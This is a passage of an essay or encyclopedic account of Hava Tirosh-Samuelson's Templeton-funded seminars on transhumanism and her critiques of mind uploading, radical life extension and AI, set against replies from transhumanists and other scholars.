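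The second year's fellows, Braden Allenby and Daniel Sarewitz, were ASU professors who already sat on the project's organising committee. They lectured on what it would mean to design "better" people. The theme for 2008–09 was law, religion and the convergence of new technologies, with a workshop on the future of democracy. Her CV lists no year on the environment, which is surprising given her other work. The last year was devoted to presentations by seminar members, though the proposal had included plans for an international conference of 100 scholars.

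Philip Hefner, a Lutheran theologian and former editor of *Zygon* who addressed the seminar in April 2008, changed her thinking about transhumanism. He calls human beings "created co-creators", meaning that God made them creative and that technology expresses their nature. He also distinguishes "upper-case Transhumanism", the prediction of a new species, from "lower-case transhumanism", the everyday belief that it is good to improve human abilities and repair defects. Hefner was born with spina bifida, and modern medicine had given him an active life into his seventies. In *History and the Future of Science and Religion*, Tirosh-Samuelson (2010) wrote that his approach had enabled her to reconsider her resistance to transhumanism and take a more nuanced position.

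### The *Global Spiral* issue

The project reached transhumanists in June 2008, when *The Global Spiral*, Metanexus's online magazine, published a special issue she edited. It contained five papers from a workshop at ASU that April. In her introduction, *Engaging Transhumanism*, she wrote that the movement was not significant in itself but that the cultural forces behind it were.

The contributors held different views of transhumanism. Don Ihde, a philosopher of technology, described the movement's hopes as "technofantasy", a kind of magical thinking that ignores how ambiguous real technologies are. He also rejected the claim, which Tirosh-Samuelson had made three years earlier, that technologies are neutral. Jean-Pierre Dupuy, a French philosopher, argued that the ambition to redesign humanity ends by making humanity obsolete. Katherine Hayles, a literary critic, thought transhumanists oversimplified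 but were asking valuable questions about how people and technology develop together. Andrew Pickering, a sociologist of science, found them less imaginative than the British cyberneticians of the 1940s and 1950s, who had studied brains and machines as self-adjusting systems. Ted Peters, a Lutheran theologian, said transhumanists underestimated the human tendency to use good things for evil.

None of the contributors was a transhumanist, and transhumanists noticed. The Australian philosopher Russell Blackford began responding to the issue on his blog the same month, in *On engaging transhumanism* (2008). The project may not have excluded transhumanists completely, though. The transhumanist sociologist James Hughes probably presented a paper at ASU, since its file name includes "ASU" and the date 26 March 2007. In it, Hughes (2007) argued that many religious people can accept human enhancement.

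Early in 2009, Metanexus published replies by ten transhumanist authors in a second special issue of *The Global Spiral*. Seven of them were associated with the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a transhumanist think tank, according to IEET's *Global Spiral Publishes Ten Defenses of Transhumanism* (2009). In 2011 Metanexus published a book on the debate, *H+: Transhumanism and Its Critics*, which includes an essay by Tirosh-Samuelson.

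### Later projects and two books

The seminar's own book was *Building Better Humans?* (2012), which she edited with Kenneth Mossman, an ASU colleague. One of her two chapters is about three British scientists who published visions of a remade humanity in the 1920s, and whom she calls "prophets of transhumanism" in *H-: Engaging Transhumanism*. Julian Huxley wanted people to plan their own evolution. J. B. S. Haldane gave eugenics a large part in the ideal society, though he criticised eugenicists who misused the science of heredity. J. D. Bernal expected science to replace religion as the dominant social force.

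She took up the neglected theme of eschatology in her next project, "The Transhumanist Imagination" (2012–14), with J. Benjamin Hurlbut, an ASU scholar who studies science and society. The Templeton Foundation gave the project $200,000 through the Historical Society at Boston University, according to ASU News. At one workshop, Hurlbut and Margo Lipstin of Harvard spoke about "technological messianism" at Singularity University, a Silicon Valley organisation that teaches executives about fast-moving technologies. The project led to *Perfecting Human Futures* (2016), which she and Hurlbut edited. Her CV lists one review for each of the two edited volumes, both in the journal *NanoEthics*, so they probably had a fairly small academic readership.

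In her later projects, transhumanism became one case within the larger question of how religion, science and technology interact in public life. She ran a seminar on the "post-secular moment" from 2014 to 2016 with Linell Cady, who directed ASU's Center for the Study of Religion and Conflict. In *Religion, Science, and Technology in the Post-Secular Age*, Tirosh-Samuelson (2017) connected that idea with transhumanism. A pilot project called "Beyond Secularization" followed in 2016–18, with $217,000 from the Templeton Religion Trust, a sister body of the foundation. The trust then paid $1.73 million for a full version, which her CV dates to 2019–22. The Arizona Board of Regents lists it as running until June 2024, with Hurlbut as principal investigator and Tirosh-Samuelson and Gaymon Bennett as co-investigators.

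### The Judaism, Science and Medicine Group

The Templeton projects drew on several religions, and much of the theology in them was Christian. Tirosh-Samuelson helped found the Judaism, Science and Medicine Group in 2008 to address specifically Jewish questions. She manages the international society and organises its annual conferences, which have covered neuroscience, evolution, mental health, and disability and the new genetics. Norbert Samuelson, who held a chair in Jewish studies at ASU, drew on the group's early meetings in *Reflections on the Distinctness of Judaism and the Sciences*, where he tried to explain how Jewish discussions of science differ from discussions of science and religion in general.

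In 2024, ASU News also listed artificial intelligence among the controversial issues discussed at the group's conferences, along with biotechnology and climate change. No conference title in her CV up to March 2020 mentions AI, so the sessions on it either came later or were part of meetings on other subjects.

### Did Templeton money shape the work?

The investor John Templeton set up his foundation in 1987, and it has become one of the largest funders of research on religion and science. ASU's Center for the Study of Religion and Conflict introduced the Templeton Research Lectures by citing an urgent need for "constructive dialogue" between science and the world's religious traditions. According to the figures in Tirosh-Samuelson's CV, Templeton organizations gave about $2.5 million between 2005 and 2022 to projects that she led or helped to lead, with more than two-thirds of it coming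 from the last grant.

In January 2009, Blackford wrote in *How to avoid a spiral of nonsense* that large amounts of Templeton money had gone into two lecture series "highly critical of transhumanism". The criticism has some merit. The proposal predicted harm to equality and the environment before the research began. It named the transhumanist philosopher Nick Bostrom and the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler as possible fellows, but neither was a fellow in the first two years. Tirosh-Samuelson was also on the academic advisory board of Metanexus, the institute that administered the grant. Both she and Metanexus disclosed this position.

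It is much harder to argue that the money determined her conclusions. In 2001, four years before the first Templeton grant in her CV, she was already asking whether people should change human nature. Hefner, whom she invited with Templeton funds, made her less hostile to transhumanism. The foundation more likely influenced the choice of questions, because a programme for dialogue between science and religion attracts scholars who already believe that religion has something to say about technology. A secular funder might have paid for the same seminar but asked for more time on whether the technologies would work.

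## What does she object to in transhumanism, and how have others answered?

Tirosh-Samuelson's objections to transhumanism have grown sharper. In her 2008 editorial for Metanexus she mostly described the movement and doubted its optimism. By 2021 she was calling it idolatry, and in 2026 she came out against artificial intelligence (AI) as well. Transhumanists have complained from the start that she attributes to all of them beliefs that only some hold.

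Blackford made this complaint in *On engaging transhumanism*. Tirosh-Samuelson's editorial began by calling transhumanism a "cluster" of scenarios, but then presented one of them, the transfer of human minds into machines, as the movement's goal. Blackford pointed out that transhumanists disagree about whether such a transfer is possible and whether anyone would survive it. She also relied heavily on one book, Simon Young's *Designer Evolution*, which most transhumanists he knew disliked. Young believes that evolution has a purpose and that humanity is its peak, and she presented these as transhumanist beliefs. She also described the movement as hostile to environmentalism. Blackford replied that a person can favour human enhancement, and even genetically engineered crops, and still oppose the logging of old forests.

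Natasha Vita-More, who edited the transhumanists' replies, wondered in Metanexus' *Introduction to "H+: Transhumanism Answers Its Critics"* why the critics had not simply emailed the people they were writing about. These complaints are fair when applied to the editorial. In her later work, Tirosh-Samuelson is more careful about who believes what, though not always in her conclusions.

### A secularist faith

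In her 2012 article, Tirosh-Samuelson first distinguishes two movements that use the word "posthuman". Cultural posthumanists, mostly scholars in the humanities, reject the idea that "man" is the centre and measure of things. They draw partly on Donna Haraway's "Cyborg Manifesto" (1985), which used the figure of a half-human, half-machine being to question the boundaries between nature and culture and between humans and animals. Technological posthumanists include the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. They use "posthuman" to mean a being, descended from or made by humans, whose capacities so far exceed ours that it no longer counts as human.

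Both groups deny that human nature is fixed. But the cultural group criticises the Enlightenment's faith in reason, while the technological group wants to extend it. Tirosh-Samuelson finds religious themes mainly in the technological group.

She treats transhumanism as the passage from the human to the posthuman, and she distinguishes two strands within it. Some transhumanists want to enhance people now, with drugs, gene therapy and treatments for ageing, a strand she calls "straightforwardly secular". Others look forward to immortality inside computers, and she thinks their outlook is apocalyptic.

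Her evidence is partly historical. Julian Huxley, whom she credits with coining the word "transhumanism" in 1957, had called for a "religion without revelation" thirty years earlier. She also lists what transhumanists share with religious believers, such as the pursuit of perfection, the wish to end suffering and the conviction that history is moving towards something better. They differ mainly in method, since believers rely on prayer, ritual and moral discipline, while transhumanists rely on technology.

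Her most detailed parallel is with religious eschatology, drawing on the work of Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion. Ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers felt alienated from the present world and expected a sudden break with it, followed by a new world and purified bodies. Kurzweil expects a similar break, the singularity, when self-improving machines will make change explosively fast, and he thinks people will then live on as software. In his account, evolution rather than God brings about this transformation. She adds that Kurzweil has speculated about using technology to bring back his dead father.

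The apocalyptic parallel is convincing for Kurzweil. The list of shared features is weaker, because most of it would also fit a communist or a public health campaigner. Her conclusion that transhumanism as a whole functions as a religion also goes beyond her evidence, since she herself calls the enhancement strand secular. The philosopher Boris Rähme prefers to call transhumanism an ideology, since few transhumanists believe in anything supernatural. Vita-More also disputes the history. She dates the movement to the late 1980s and early 1990s, especially to a 1990 essay by the philosopher Max More, and calls the emphasis on Huxley a red herring.

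Even a close resemblance to religion would not make transhumanism wrong. People prayed for healing long before they had antibiotics, but that is no reason to reject antibiotics. It would also be odd for a scholar who wants religion included in public debate to use "religious" as a criticism. In 2012 she mostly used the label to help explain the movement's appeal, not to criticize it.

The resemblance is more useful as a guide to where transhumanists may go wrong. In his dissertation, *Transhumanism*, Sherbert (2024) argues that the movement has inherited both beneficial and dangerous structures from Christianity. Among the dangerous ones he counts an unwavering faith in future events that nothing can alter. Such faith is a fault in anyone's reasoning, and readers can check for it case by case. Someone who expects the singularity in a particular year and explains away every setback has this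 fault, but someone who pays for research on ageing and waits for the results does not.

### Can a person live on as a copy?

Mind uploading is a proposal to copy a person's mental patterns into a computer so that the person lives on there. Its advocates think a person is essentially a pattern in the brain, which could move to another medium as a song moves from vinyl to a phone. Tirosh-Samuelson rejected this in an August 2016 lecture at Chautauqua, a summer centre for lectures and the arts in New York State. According to The Chautauquan Daily's *Tirosh-Samuelson Isn't Down with Transhumanism*, she said that transhumanists want people "to commit suicide in a sense". In an interview with the theologian Ted Peters, Patheos' *Religious Transhumanism 6. Jewish?* (2023), she argued that being "me" requires a body, so whatever runs on the computer would only be a digital representation of her.

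Suppose a scanner records every detail of a woman's brain without harming her, and a computer runs the recording. The program remembers her childhood and believes it is her. But she is still in the scanner, having thoughts the program doesn't have, so they are two individuals. If she dies a week later, it is little comfort to her that the program is still running. Now suppose the scanner destroys her brain as it reads it. The program is the same as before, and it is hard to see how killing the woman could turn a copy of her into her.

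Transhumanists have two good replies. One draws on the British philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Blackford mentions. Parfit argued that what matters in survival is having someone in the future whose memories, intentions and character continue one's own, rather than strict identity. On this view, the woman has reason to care about the program much as she cares about her own future self, even if it is not strictly her.

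The other reply uses a different procedure, in which surgeons replace her neurons one at a time with electronic parts that do the same job, while she stays awake and notices nothing. It is hard to say when she dies. Her body already replaces much of its matter over the years, as Jonas stressed, so keeping the same matter can't be what makes her the same person.

Tirosh-Samuelson's stated reason is not an answer to either reply. It doesn't quite apply to Kurzweil either, since he predicts, in a passage she quoted in 2012, that "software-based humans" will have virtual bodies, and physical ones made of swarms of tiny robots. She would have to show that a person needs a biological body, and the scanner case supports her better than her own argument does.

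The case makes uploading by copying look like a poor way to survive, but some transhumanists already doubt that such uploading would work, and most of the transhumanist programme does not depend on it. Aubrey de Grey, who contributed to the 2009 replies, wants to repair ageing bodies, which would not turn anyone into a copy.

### Death and suffering

She appeals to mortality in her argument against de Grey, telling Peters that people need to live rightly because they are going to die, and that this is both the beauty and the tragedy of being human. She thinks much longer lives would bring more war, boredom and emptiness to a planet that can barely sustain its present population. At Chautauqua she added that a virtual world without suffering would also lack sex, desire and the failures that help give life meaning.

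The first part of this argument is weaker than it seems, because a cure for ageing would still leave people open to accidents, violence and new diseases. If knowing that they will die gives people's choices weight, those who live to 300 will know it too. If the length of a life matters instead, she needs to explain why 90 years is about right and 300 is too many. Her predictions about war and boredom could be true, but they are guesses about a society nobody has seen, and she herself says that most forecasts of the future fail.

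Tirosh-Samuelson and the transhumanists are closer on suffering than they sound. *Transhumanist Values* (Bostrom, 2003) lists the elimination of "unnecessary suffering" among the movement's aims, which leaves room for the strain of learning something difficult or the grief of losing a friend. Tirosh-Samuelson welcomes medicine and calls a healthy life a good goal. They disagree about how much suffering is necessary, and neither has a precise answer.

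She also appeals to the Jewish doctrine that God will resurrect the dead. This doctrine is good evidence that the rabbis valued the body, since they expected people to get their bodies back. But it also expresses the hope that death will not be final, so it gives little support to the idea that human dignity depends on mortality. She does not claim to speak for all Jews on these questions, and told Peters that others might be more open to transhumanism.

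### Eyeglasses and merging with machines

Other speakers at Chautauqua that week had argued that AI and robotic bodies continue a long line of human technology, from stone tools to reading glasses. Tirosh-Samuelson replied by distinguishing two kinds of transcendence. "Horizontal" transcendence modestly improves human life, as glasses do. "Vertical" transcendence is an attempt to leave the human condition and turn the species into something else, for example by merging with machines to become immortal and superintelligent. Her distinction is close to Hefner's contrast between lower-case and upper-case transhumanism.

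Her examples are clear, but most of the technologies that people argue about fall between them. Putting a device inside the body can't be enough to make a change vertical, or pacemakers would count. Going beyond natural ability can't be enough either, because vaccinated people resist diseases that killed their ancestors. The same brain implant might restore movement to one patient and let a healthy user control a machine by thought. The distinction therefore seems to depend on the purpose or overall result of a change, not on the device. A long series of horizontal steps could also add up to a vertical change, even if she would forbid none of them.

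She agreed with Jonas's point about cure and enhancement, but it makes her own line harder to draw. Although a vague boundary can still be real, like the one between childhood and adulthood, hers would not help a doctor or a regulator decide about a particular implant.

Max More answered a similar criticism in *H+: True Transhumanism*, his 2009 Metanexus piece against Don Ihde. He insisted that transhumanists want continual improvement, not perfection or paradise, and he had coined the word "extropia" for a goal that always stays ahead of the people pursuing it. Tirosh-Samuelson similarly told Peters that people can approach perfection but never reach it. But she wants people to improve above all in their ability to sustain what Buber called I-Thou relations, while More wants them to improve in intelligence, health and freedom.

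More rebuts the charge that transhumanists expect a perfect world, but not the charge of vertical transcendence, because he defines transhumanism partly as the pursuit of intelligent life "beyond its currently human form". He accepts Tirosh-Samuelson's description and sees nothing wrong with the aim. He also wants each person to decide which changes to make. The human species would not end if only some people chose to become posthuman, so she would need to show that competition or pressure would eventually leave everyone else without a real choice.

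### Had transhumanists ignored the dangers of AI?

The Chautauquan Daily also reported her as saying that transhumanists had only just begun to consider that AI might do harm. They had been considering it for many years. Bostrom's 2002 paper on how humanity might become extinct included a badly programmed superintelligence as one possible cause. In 2009 More complained that critics ignored "innumerable papers" on advanced AI and other threats to human existence, and he thought transhumanists already worried about risk too much. Tirosh-Samuelson's own 2012 article cites a 2005 book by the AI researcher Hugo de Garis about whether humanity should build godlike machines at all. The reporter's paraphrase may have dropped a qualification, but the criticism as reported is unfair.

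Some of the newspaper's other details are unreliable. It reported that Kurzweil had postponed his date for the singularity from 2030 to 2045, but he had given 2045 in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and kept it in his 2024 sequel. The 2030 date may come from confusion with 2029, the year he expects machines to reach human-level intelligence. The newspaper also put Moravec on the National Science Board. Tirosh-Samuelson probably meant William Sims Bainbridge, a transhumanist whom her 2012 article places at the National Science Foundation.

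### Idols and false messiahs

In the early 2020s she went from calling transhumanism a faith to calling it a false one. Her fullest statement of this view is "The Paradoxes of Transhumanism" (2021), which *Transhumanism, Religion, and Techno-Idolatry* (Sherbert 2025) quotes at length. She draws on the philosophers Moshe Halbertal and Avishai Margalit, who have written on the Jewish idea of idolatry. Idolaters, in her sense, mistake a made object for the god itself, when it could at most be a sign of one. She argues that transhumanists do this when they expect salvation from machines, and that the public does something similar when it reveres Steve Jobs or Mark Zuckerberg and devotes itself to their products.

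In "The Transhumanist Pied Pipers" (2022) she also accused transhumanism of "false messianism". For Jewish readers the phrase recalls figures such as Sabbatai Zevi, who convinced much of the Jewish world in 1665 that he was the messiah and converted to Islam the next year. She told Patheos that in her understanding of Judaism the future depends on both God and people, and that humans cannot know what will happen in the distant future. Christians have made similar charges. Pope Francis, whom Peters quotes in *Technological Salvation?*, called it idolatry to substitute a human artefact for God.

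The charge of putting a machine in God's place does not apply to an atheist like Blackford, who regards theology as speculation about a being that does not exist. To persuade him, Tirosh-Samuelson has to restate it in secular terms, as a warning against trusting technology more than the evidence allows.

Religious transhumanists answer differently because they believe in God. The Christian Transhumanist Association's *Religious Transhumanism and Its Critics*, which contains her "Pied Pipers" chapter, lists the Mormon Lincoln Cannon and the Christian Micah Redding among its contributors. Redding sees enhancement as an extension of God's creative work. Mormon transhumanists believe that God means humans to progress towards godhood, partly through technology. Neither view replaces God with a machine. Her real dispute with Cannon is about doctrine. She holds that people should imitate God but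 never become God, though she concedes that some Jewish mystics entertained the idea of becoming God.

In *Hyperagency and Hope*, More turns the accusation around, arguing that many critics of transhumanism idolise the "natural" limits of human biology. He and Tirosh-Samuelson both use "idol" to mean something people have wrongly put beyond question. She is open to his charge when she treats mortality as essential to human dignity, but less so when she gives practical reasons against very long lives.

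Sherbert offers the most detailed scholarly reply. He accepts that idolatry is a real danger but says she confuses idols with fetishes. An idol replaces the divine, whereas a fetish is a made object that people treat as a channel for something beyond it. He takes his examples from her own tradition. The shofar, a ram's horn, is blown at the Jewish New Year to call people to repent, and nobody takes it for God. The golden calf in Exodus shows that an object becomes an idol when it stops pointing beyond itself. Drawing on the French philosopher Jacques Derrida's idea that genuine hope keeps the future open, Sherbert concludes that a technology such as AI can express a hope for change without becoming an idol. It becomes one when people treat a particular future as certain, as he thinks Kurzweil does by setting a date for the singularity.

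The distinction corrects her argument without overturning it, since she could make the same charge against Kurzweil without the word "fetish". Sherbert also weakens the distinction by following Derrida in holding that all production involves fetishism, which makes the term too broad to separate healthy attachments from unhealthy ones. Sherbert's comparison fits Cannon and Redding best, because the shofar points to a God who is supposed to exist apart from it, while a secular transhumanist's hope for uploading points only to better technology.

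In the 2021 essay, Tirosh-Samuelson blames transhumanism for making everyone addicted to technology and connects it with loneliness, racism, political extremism and the sale of personal data. Sherbert's other, more damaging objection is that the essay conflates a small group of futurists with the whole of modern capitalism and digital culture. Companies can profit from personal data whether or not their managers are transhumanists. In 2012 Tirosh-Samuelson herself estimated the movement at about 5,000 people, so she needs evidence of how its ideas led to these harms.

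### Her statements on AI

She made the connection to AI explicit in a debate that Peters (2026) published as *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Hava Tirosh-Samuelson*. She argued against the motion that society should support the advance of AI to enhance humanity and even to generate a posthuman species. She agreed with most of Pope Leo XIV's criticism of AI in *Magnifica Humanitas*, but she asked for careful regulation, while he wanted AI "disarmed".

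She wrote, "I oppose AI", because she thought it did broad harm to human life. She granted that it had done good, especially in medicine, but she objected to lost jobs, surveillance by authoritarian governments, the political power of technology billionaires, damage to education, loneliness, and the use of water and rare minerals. She traced all this to transhumanism, which in her view "gave us AI". She ended by citing the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm, who wrote in 1955 that humanity had to choose between "robotism" and humanism.

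Arvin Gouw, a medical researcher who also writes on theology, answered her in the same debate. He objected that she treats AI, enhancement, transhumanism and posthumanism as one thing, when a doctor who uses AI to diagnose cancer is not replacing humanity. He also thought she had copied the transhumanists' belief in inevitable progress but replaced progress with destruction. He argued that exploitation, inequality and misinformation are older than AI, and he would rather ask who owns the technology, who benefits and who bears the risks. But he agreed with her that technical progress is not moral progress and that AI should be judged by its effects on vulnerable people.

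Gouw is right about the first point. The history doesn't support Tirosh-Samuelson either, since she dates the beginnings of AI to the cybernetics of the 1950s, decades before the organised transhumanist movement that Vita-More describes. AI researchers such as the roboticist Moravec supplied many of the movement's ideas, so at least some of the influence ran from AI to transhumanism. Gouw's charge of fatalism is only partly fair. Tirosh-Samuelson does describe a progression from enhanced humans to human obsolescence, and she fears that regulation may have come too late, but she ends by calling the outcome a choice.

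Her proposals are more moderate than "I oppose AI" suggests. She wants people to learn about AI and the ideology she sees behind it, and the makers of AI to answer for the damage they cause. She would tax technology companies to compensate people who have lost their livelihoods and people whose work the companies used, fraudulently in her view, to train their systems. Someone who rejects her whole account of transhumanism could still support that tax.
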